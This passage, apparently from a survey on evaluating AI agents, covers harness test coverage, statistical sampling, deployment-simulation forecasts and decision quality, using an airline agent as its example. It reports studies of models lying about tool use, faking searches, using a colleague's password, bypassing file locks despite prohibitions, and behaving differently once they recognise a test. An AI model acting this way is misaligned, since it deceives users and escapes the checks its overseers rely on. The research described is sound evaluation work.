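|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
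| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

About 38% of the inserted faults (mutants) were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault. Coverage alone therefore doesn't predict how many faults the tests catch. SWE-agent's tests ran a far larger share of its code than Browser Use's did, but caught a slightly smaller share of the faults. The true detection rates may all be somewhat higher, because Xiong and colleagues divide by all the mutants they generated, including any equivalent ones, which don't change the program's behaviour and so can't be detected by any test.

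They conclude that developers pay too little attention to code that depends on the model. Their figures support this for line coverage, since in eight of the ten projects the tests covered a smaller share of this code than of the whole project. But average branch coverage was higher in this code (41%) than in the whole project (37%). They also measured coverage only from the automated tests that come with each project. Running an agent on a benchmark exercises its harness too, but nobody measured how much.

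Kimi Code, a coding agent, has by far the best coverage, and RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research and development, has the worst, partly because it has only 75 tests for about 44,500 lines of code. But the number of tests doesn't explain coverage in general. Aider and PR-Agent are about the same size and have almost the same number of tests (489 and 478), yet Aider's tests cover twice as much of the code that depends on the model.

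Xiong and colleagues contrast Kimi Code with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and attribute Kimi Code's results to reusable tools for setting up tests. All ten projects use mocks extensively, but a mock reply only reaches the deeper code if it has the structure that each part of the harness expects. Kimi Code's developers built scripted models that produce valid sequences of replies, and local servers that imitate the services an agent contacts. With tools like these, an airline developer could script a cancellation, a timeout and a second attempt in a few lines, then vary any step. OpenClaw's developers organise their mocks less systematically, so they often have to rebuild such a situation for each test. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the tests in two projects, and other differences between them may also matter.

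### Which decisions in the code go untested

To find gaps in test coverage, Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 decisions in the code that depends on the model. Tests reached every outcome of 26% of these decisions and some outcomes of another 25%, but never reached the remaining half.

Tests covered every outcome for 38% of decisions in code that handles tool calls, compared with 18% in code that recovers from errors, 18% in code that processes what tools return, and 14% in code that coordinates the steps of a task. Tool calls have a fixed format, so developers can easily write valid and invalid examples, but to test recovery they have to recreate everything that happened before the error. Coverage was highest, at 50%, for checks on whether an action is allowed, because a test can simply make the check return "yes" or "no". That figure comes from only 30 decisions, and such tests show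 whether the harness obeys the check, not whether the rule behind it is right.

The weak results for recovery matter to the airline. When `book_reservation` times out after a cancellation, the model has the information it needs to check for the new booking only if the harness reports the timeout correctly and keeps the earlier messages. If the harness drops the error, the model's final message to Ruiz may confirm both the cancellation and the new booking. A tester who read only that message would blame the model for a fault in the harness.

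### Bugs found by generated tests

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for untested harness code. It gives the model guidance on what each part of the harness requires from the others, and lets it look up the relevant definitions. After two hours per project, the new tests raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points.

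The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the existing tests could not detect. It found 43, compared with two for the better-performing general test generators. Without the guidance and lookups, it found 15. The full version missed 83% of the bugs, even though the researchers had specified which functions or classes to test.

In recent releases of the same projects, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. These confirmations are stronger evidence than the comparison with other generators, because the developers had no stake in HarnessTester.

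One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. It saves a history of its actions and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets first. The code removed secrets from ordinary text but did not remove them from lists inside other lists, which the agent might use to represent rows of a table. HarnessTester's test put an invented credential in such a list, saved the history, and found the credential in the file. This bug could leak a user's password even if the model handled it correctly, so evaluating whether an agent protects privacy requires testing the harness as well as the model's choices.

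The guidance that helped HarnessTester find more bugs also nearly doubled its gains in coverage. Higher coverage may explain the extra bugs, but the guidance also made the tests more realistic, which may have helped independently. Across projects, coverage and the number of bugs found seem only loosely related. In 100 functions from each project, HarnessTester found five bugs in Kimi Code and 16 in RD-Agent, but only seven in GPT Researcher, where existing tests covered 11% of the lines that depend on the model.

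### Coverage inside the model and in the prompt

Some researchers derive the declared set from the model's internal activity. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) feed a model 100 harmful prompts, record the numbers it computes internally, and extract 64 directions along which those numbers vary most. One of their six criteria is the share of these directions that at least one test prompt strongly activates. Older criteria count activity in all of a model's neurons, so almost any new text can raise them. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a set of safety tests, the neuron criteria rose by 22% on average and theirs by less than 1%. The smaller rise is better because harmless prompts don't test safety. But the directions come from the original 100 prompts, so a danger missing from those prompts may have no direction. Coverage was about 25% lower for test prompts about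 kinds of harm outside the original set than for those about kinds within it. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an airline using a commercial model usually doesn't have. Wei and colleagues tested it only on single prompts, with open models of up to 13 billion parameters, and not on agents that act over many steps.

Others start from the written requirements. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) measure how many of a prompt's requirements are covered by the tests for code that a language model wrote from it. For example, if a prompt asks for a booking system with cancellations, refunds and email notifications, tests could run all the code and still never check the refunds. To match tests to requirements automatically, they make a language model pay more attention to one requirement and see whether a test then fits the prompt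 better. They also had a model write extra tests for two sets of short Python problems. Its tests found 49% and 57% of the faults when it was given the requirements that lacked tests, and 18% and 24% when it was given the lines of code that lacked tests. One reason for the difference is that a missing feature has no lines to cover. Another may be that the model copied its expected answers from the faulty code when working from uncovered lines, because on the first set these tests triggered 61% of the faults but reported only 18%. Tambon and colleagues did not test agents, and a long airline policy would be harder to split into separate requirements. Their idea still suits the airline better than line coverage does, since most of its rules exist only as text.

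### Full coverage without an ambiguous request

Suppose the airline's tests run every statement and branch of the harness, and its simulated customers lead the agent to call all 13 tools, but every customer states exactly which booking they mean. Tool, statement and branch coverage are all 100%, but the tests provide no evidence of whether the agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear.

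Ruiz's unclear refund request, which could refer to either of her two bookings to Denver, could be added as another test. A careless agent looks up her profile, opens one of the bookings and cancels it. It calls the same tools in the same order as for a clear request, and the harness runs the same code. This is the mistake the airline wants to detect, but adding the test would not raise tool, path, statement or branch coverage. Boundary coverage wouldn't change either, because a booking number for the wrong trip is not an extreme value.

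Execution coverage measures what the agent and its code did, but whether the agent should ask for clarification depends on what the customer left out. To test this, the airline has to vary the request and keep the tools the same. It could write three tasks for each of the six tools that change its database: one with a clear request, one with a missing detail, and one in which the customer changes their mind before the agent acts. The second and third tasks might not increase execution coverage, but they would test whether the agent asks for the missing detail and whether it stops when the customer changes their mind.

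Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test leads the agent to call `cancel_reservation`, the airline has no evidence about how the agent behaves when it cancels a real ticket. The same is true of harness code that no test has run. Coverage reports are an easy way to find situations that the test suite has left out, but 100% coverage isn't enough to justify deployment.

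## Whether tests resemble deployment, and how many runs are enough

An airline can add ambiguous refund requests to its test suite and still misjudge how often its agent cancels the wrong ticket, because coverage only shows whether the suite includes a situation. The suite is representative if it gives each situation the same weight as in real use, and precise if it has enough runs to keep chance from distorting the result.

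Suppose passengers make ten kinds of request, and the airline writes one task for each and runs it once. Its coverage of request types is 100%. But 70% of real requests are flight changes, which the agent handles correctly 95% of the time, while it handles the other nine kinds correctly only 60% of the time. On average, the suite will give a success rate of

$$\frac{0.95 + 9 \times 0.60}{10} = 63.5\% ,$$

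whereas the rate in real use is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 84.5\%$. With only ten runs, the measured rate also has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The suite passes on coverage and fails on representativeness and precision.

The airline can correct the weights without writing new tasks by multiplying the success rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real traffic and adding the results. More runs would improve precision. Neither step adds situations missing from the suite, and even a suite sampled from real traffic can miss rare ones. If one passenger in 5,000 says "stop" halfway through a cancellation, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of including no such passenger. The airline should test "stop" deliberately, then give it a weight of 1 in 5,000 when estimating the overall failure rate.

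### What a clean record allows

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

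$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The number of clean runs needed depends on how serious the harm is. An airline that accepts a misquoted price in one conversation in a hundred needs 300 clean runs. If it accepts an unconfirmed cancellation in at most one conversation in 10,000, it needs 30,000. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to calculate that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

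### Repeated runs of one task

The rule of three requires independent runs. Suppose 2% of bookings include an infant, and the agent mishandles all of them. The airline could run Ana Ruiz's request 300 times without a failure, because she travels alone. If it drew 300 bookings at random instead, the chance of missing the problem would be $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.2%. Repeating Ruiz's request shows how consistently the agent handles it, but not how the agent handles bookings with infants.

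Princeton's final airline results appear to come from three attempts at each of 26 tasks. An agent that completed all 78 runs without a failure would seem to have a failure rate below 3.8%. But if the three attempts at each task always agreed, there would be only 26 independent results, and the upper limit on the agent's failure rate for new tasks of the same kind would be about 11%.

Real data can be almost as dependent as that. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a judge model rate the realism of 90 audits of coding agents, made by combining each of ten real coding sessions with three models and three scenarios. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in realism. Under the survey formula applied earlier to near-duplicate tasks, the 90 audits give about as much information as 11 independent ones,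 so Lim and Neo were right to base their confidence interval on the ten sessions.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Testers may also want to know how often real use will produce a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this from the kinds that appeared exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these in $n$ conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains an unseen kind is

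$$\frac{f_1}{n} .$$

Suppose the airline reads 200 test conversations and finds 12 failures. Six are misquoted prices and three are missing confirmations. The other three are a refund to the wrong card, a lost seat for an infant and a reply in the wrong language. These last three kinds each appeared once, so the estimate is $3/200 = 1.5\%$. In 100,000 real conversations, about 1,500 would contain a kind of failure the airline has not yet seen.

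Three of the 200 conversations (1.5%) contain a failure that would be new to someone who had read only the other 199. AgentAssay also uses items that appeared once to estimate unseen paths, but it estimates how many paths exist, not how often an unfamiliar one will occur.

The estimate assumes that the airline drew its tests independently and in the same way as real conversations arise. A handwritten suite breaks this assumption. If the testers write one task for every strange case they can think of, most kinds of failure will appear once and the estimate will be far too high. If they write only about flight changes, every kind of failure they find may appear several times, and the estimate would be zero even though nobody has tested a refund.

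### Forecasts from real conversations

The most direct way to make tests representative is to build them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge labelled the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compared the two sets of results.

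The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
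| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very close, even though the rate had more than tripled. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

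Williams and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Their method predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted seven.

A forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulated conversations did better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average error was no lower. They did better on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the outcomes. The method looks useful for spotting large changes, but errors of up to 21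 times are too large to rely on any single predicted rate.

#### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the test environment differs from the live system. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so differences in the environment caused most of them. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

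This is a serious problem for agents, since their next step depends on what their tools return. The airline could replay Ruiz's conversation with a new agent, but it would learn little if her ticket were no longer in the test database. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the model the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

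Real use also changes over time. In the ChatGPT data, the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those periods. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports a sudden shift in the scores of an agent used for interviews, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live version. The update may have taken time to show its full effect, somebody may have changed the live system without recording it, or different people may have been giving the interviews. Conversations that an airline samples in January may therefore not represent its passengers in August.

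#### Rare and unfamiliar failures in large samples

If a large random sample reveals no new kinds of failure, any that exist are probably rare. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. A kind that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Assuming there were no more than ten new kinds, the chance that any with at least this rate appeared fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

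This conclusion also requires the audit to notice every new kind that appears ten times. There is little evidence that it would, although in a retrospective test the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The approach can't rule out very rare disasters, such as a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

#### What outsiders can use

Independent evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of about three on average. But for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, which suggests that old chats are a poor substitute for records of agents at work.

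Lim and Neo used public records of real coding sessions instead. In each of 100 sessions, an auditor model took over partway through and played the user and the tools for up to three exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation. In one such situation, the agent's own password fails and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file. They limited how many sessions came from each project, because about 30 of 100 randomly drawn sessions would have come from a single project. This made the sample somewhat less representative but more varied, which is sensible for finding out what an agent might do.

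Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of these audits. These are not rates for ordinary work, because the auditor arranged the temptation every time. In another situation, the agent had to edit a file that the system had locked. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing such locks when the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it, but Kimi K3 continued.

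### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It labelled the replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real use.

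Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. This shows what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they think about it during a task or act on it.

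Some models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions it significantly more often than earlier models. These counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has.

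Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled a simulated robot that received hazardous instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But an especially obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

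Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence about causes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the model to take more misaligned actions in some cases. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes the opposite problem, where a model helps with harmful requests more readily because a test seems to have no real consequences. Tests can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

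*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models' saying they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* questions the usual explanation that models hide bad intentions from testers. In its experiments, models remained aware of testing even after researchers told them they were deployed. The paper suggests that some models misbehave in tests to give researchers what they seem to want.

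The effect on a measured propensity can be large. Suppose an agent skips a required confirmation 8% of the time in real use, but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises three tests in four. These figures are invented. The measured rate would be

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 8\% = 3.5\% .$$

Running the test 30,000 times would give a very precise estimate of 3.5%, which is still less than half the real rate. Evaluators sometimes conclude that they can't correct for this gap. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

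More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Lim and Neo made audits from real sessions, and a judge picked the audit as more realistic than an unrelated real session 42% of the time. The judge picked the original sessions 43% of the time and audits that a model invented from scratch 29% of the time. No model said outright in any of the 900 audits that it was in a test, though five expressed some suspicion. The airline could try the same approach by continuing some of its own past conversations.

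### Tests of one agent and deployments of many

Testing a single agent can also misrepresent deployment if the company will use several agents together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams in which a manager and eight programmers all used the same Claude model. The manager divided up the work, and the programmers couldn't message each other.

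In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both on the test data. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500, which averages $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

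With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between limiting misinformation and attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or assume that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another.

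Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice missed cases and fix them. Across models, the single agents scored 24 points higher on average, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four. One weakness is that the judge model that labelled the behaviours had seen each run's final results, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the recommender task.

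Having the programmers review each other's work and giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety requirements document. Test results from a team without these arrangements would be misleading about a team that had them, even if both teams used the same model.

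#### Agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a limited resource. In 77 scenarios, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in three of the four settings.

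| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients compete for appointments, with facts spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| The same, with all the facts in one call | 71% | 83% | 85% | 89% |

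In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the team did. An agent often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

Larger teams could become passive. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A test with four agents would have missed most of this problem.

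The coordinator had an advantage because it received everyone's requests directly, but missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues had told the clinic agents not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.

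Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each scenario 20 times, and their confidence intervals apply only to the scenarios they tested. They designed those scenarios to create competition, so the gaps they measured don't show how much worse teams would do in ordinary use.

After a storm, hundreds of airline passengers might send their own agents to rebook, and a test with one simulated customer would not show what happens when they all want the same seats. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but none of the agents did. If the airline warned every passenger's agent that the morning flight was filling up, the agents might all book the evening flight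 and leave morning seats empty.

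## Decision quality and its difference from good outcomes

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it chose. For example, an agent that books an evening flight because of a warning about the morning one may have chosen sensibly, even if the morning flight leaves half empty. The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the field, says in a Stanford Engineering article that people can't judge a decision by its outcome.

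The McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas lists six things a good decision needs. The table adds an invented example of failure for each.

| Part of a decision | How an airline agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Framing | Looks for the cheapest ticket when the passenger has to arrive by noon |
| Alternatives | Never searches for direct flights |
| Information | Relies on an old timetable |
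| Values and trade-offs | Ignores what a late arrival would cost the passenger |
| Reasoning | Treats a 10% risk as no risk |
| Commitment to action | Keeps comparing fares until the seat has gone |

### A missed connection

Suppose a passenger in London asks the agent to pick the better-value route to Athens. A direct flight costs £60 more than a route with one connection. The airline's records show that 10% of passengers miss this connection, and each of them then loses £400 on a hotel and a new ticket. The expected loss is

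$$0.10 \times £400 = £40 ,$$

so the connection is £20 better on average than paying £60 for certain. The agent books it, and the passenger misses the second flight. She is £340 worse off than if she had flown direct, but the agent still made the better choice.

The agent should choose the direct flight if the chance of a missed connection is above 15% (60/400), or if missing it would cost more than £600 (60/0.10). A passenger travelling to her sister's wedding might put the loss far above £600, so booking the connecting flight would be a bad decision for her even if she arrived on time.

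Decision quality also depends on what the agent could have found out. Suppose the agent can look up how busy the connecting airport will be. Half of all days are quiet, and 2% of passengers miss the connection. The other half are busy, and 18% miss it. An agent that checks will book the connection on quiet days, for an expected loss of £8, and the direct flight on busy days, for £60. Its average cost is £34, compared with £40 without the lookup. If the lookup costs less than £6 in time and fees, an agent that skips it has made a slightly worse decision, whatever happens to the passenger.

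### How many outcomes it takes

Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* points out that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. An evaluator could therefore ignore the odds and simply record what each connection cost. The difficulty is that chance swamps the £20 advantage. The loss on one booking is either £0 or £400, with a standard deviation of

$$£400 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = £120 .$$

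To have a 90% chance of detecting the advantage with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times 120}{20}\right)^2 \approx 380$$

bookings. About 38 of those passengers would miss their connection. If the advantage were £10 instead of £20, the number would be roughly four times as large.

This calculation still underestimates the number of bookings needed, because it treats the cost of the direct flight as known. As Walls (2016) observes in *What's a Good Decision*, an evaluator usually cannot see what the rejected option would have led to. If losses on the direct flight varied as much as those on the connection, the evaluator would need about 760 bookings of each kind. The bookings would also need to have similar prices and risks, which real ones seldom do. An evaluator who knows the odds and the stakes can score a single booking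 before the flight.

### Correct answers, good explanations and control decisions

A correct choice is one that matches an answer key. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) explains that the key may rest on different information or values from the agent's. If the person who wrote the airline's key assumed that every passenger hates connections, the agent would fail on the Athens booking. An agent that picked flights by tossing a coin would match the key half the time without making any good decisions.

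Stated reasoning is what the agent writes about its choice. An agent could write a careful paragraph about risk and then choose badly, or it could explain a good choice poorly. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a justification made up after the choice instead of a record of how the model chose.

The six control decisions, such as asking or stopping, are types of choice. Decision quality is how well the agent chooses, even when all the options are of the same type. For example, booking the connection and booking the direct flight both count as "act".

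### Outcome bias in people

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result gives the judge no new information about the decision. The standard demonstration is *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In one of its cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate.

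Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind a series of decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One doctor's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, some distance apart in a list of 15 cases. Many said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them, so the true effect of the outcome may be larger. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect with 692 people.

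Outcomes affected the students' ratings even when the students thought they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four students said they had not taken outcomes into account, although all four had done so.

Readers of medical cases may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story mentioned, so another experiment used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, the decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

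Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of decision quality. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad choice, and a run of results can correct a mistaken estimate of the odds. If one agent's passengers miss connections twice as often as another's, the airline should find out why. But when the judge already knows the odds, as in the Athens case, one missed flight adds almost no evidence about whether the choice was good.

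This matters for testing agents because testers use human verdicts to calibrate judge models. If the people who label the trajectories can see that the passenger was stranded, the judge model may learn their bias. The airline could reduce this risk by showing graders only the part of the trajectory before the result.

### Outcome bias in an agent's memory

Some agents write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next, so a single unlucky result can affect later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented situations, each with two tools that could do the same job. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent used the tool with the better record, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about the run. A fresh session of the same model received the complete record of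 both tools, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was 18 percentage points when the record did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had developed a fault. It was about four points when the record ruled this out. The effect was clear in six models and below ten points in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

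Nakayashiki also told the model to judge, before it wrote the lesson, whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. This lowered the rate to 7.5%. Giving the model the same neutral instructions after successes and failures instead, and letting it say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate further, to 3.1%. The models named a tool but never ran one, and each read only one lesson, so the study doesn't show how such errors build up. But an airline agent that concluded "always book direct" from one missed connection would cost its passengers an average of £20 on every similar booking.

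### Comparing choices with a computed optimum

The most direct way to score a decision without using its outcome is to calculate the best choice and measure how far the agent's choice was from it. Kingston and colleagues did this with five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. For each game, a program very closely approximated an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters then played against four kinds of opponent. After each move, the researchers used a separate request to ask the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves, without showing it the move it had just made.

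The study scores each decision on eight properties.

| Property | What the score examines |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Whether renaming the options changes the choice |
| Adaptivity | Whether play gets closer to the best response over many hands |
| Randomisation | Value lost by the chosen action, compared with a random player's loss |
| Payoff sensitivity | Whether rescaling every payoff, which should make no difference, changes the choice |
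| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities are better calibrated than equal odds |
| Sequential rationality | Choices in positions that good play almost never reaches |
| Belief | How accurate the stated belief is, and whether the action fits it |
| Value of information | How much of the benefit of finding things out the agent obtains |

The two parts of the belief property can give different verdicts on one move. In Kuhn poker there are three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. Suppose the model holds the queen and its opponent bets another chip. In equilibrium, an opponent who opens the betting does so three times as often with the king as with the jack, so the chance of a king is 75%. Suppose the model says 50%. The study measures the error as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

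$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert 0.50 - 0.75\rvert + \lvert 0.50 - 0.25\rvert\right) = 0.25 .$$

Calling the bet wins three chips if the opponent has the jack and loses one otherwise. The correct probability of a jack is 0.25, so calling is worth $0.25 \times 3 - 0.75 \times 1 = 0$, the same as folding, and either action is fine. The model believes the probability is 0.5, which would make calling worth $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ chip, so by its own belief it should call. If it folds, its action is acceptable but inconsistent with its wrong belief. A record of wins and losses would show only that the model lost its first chip.

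#### When a score means nothing

A model that does the same thing in every situation will sometimes match the optimum by chance. Kingston and colleagues therefore built a gate that withholds a belief score, and prints the reason, if the model never faced two different situations, if there were too few distinct games, or if the model gave the same action and belief whatever it saw. Only the last reason is a finding about the model. The gate let through 123 of 180 belief scores.

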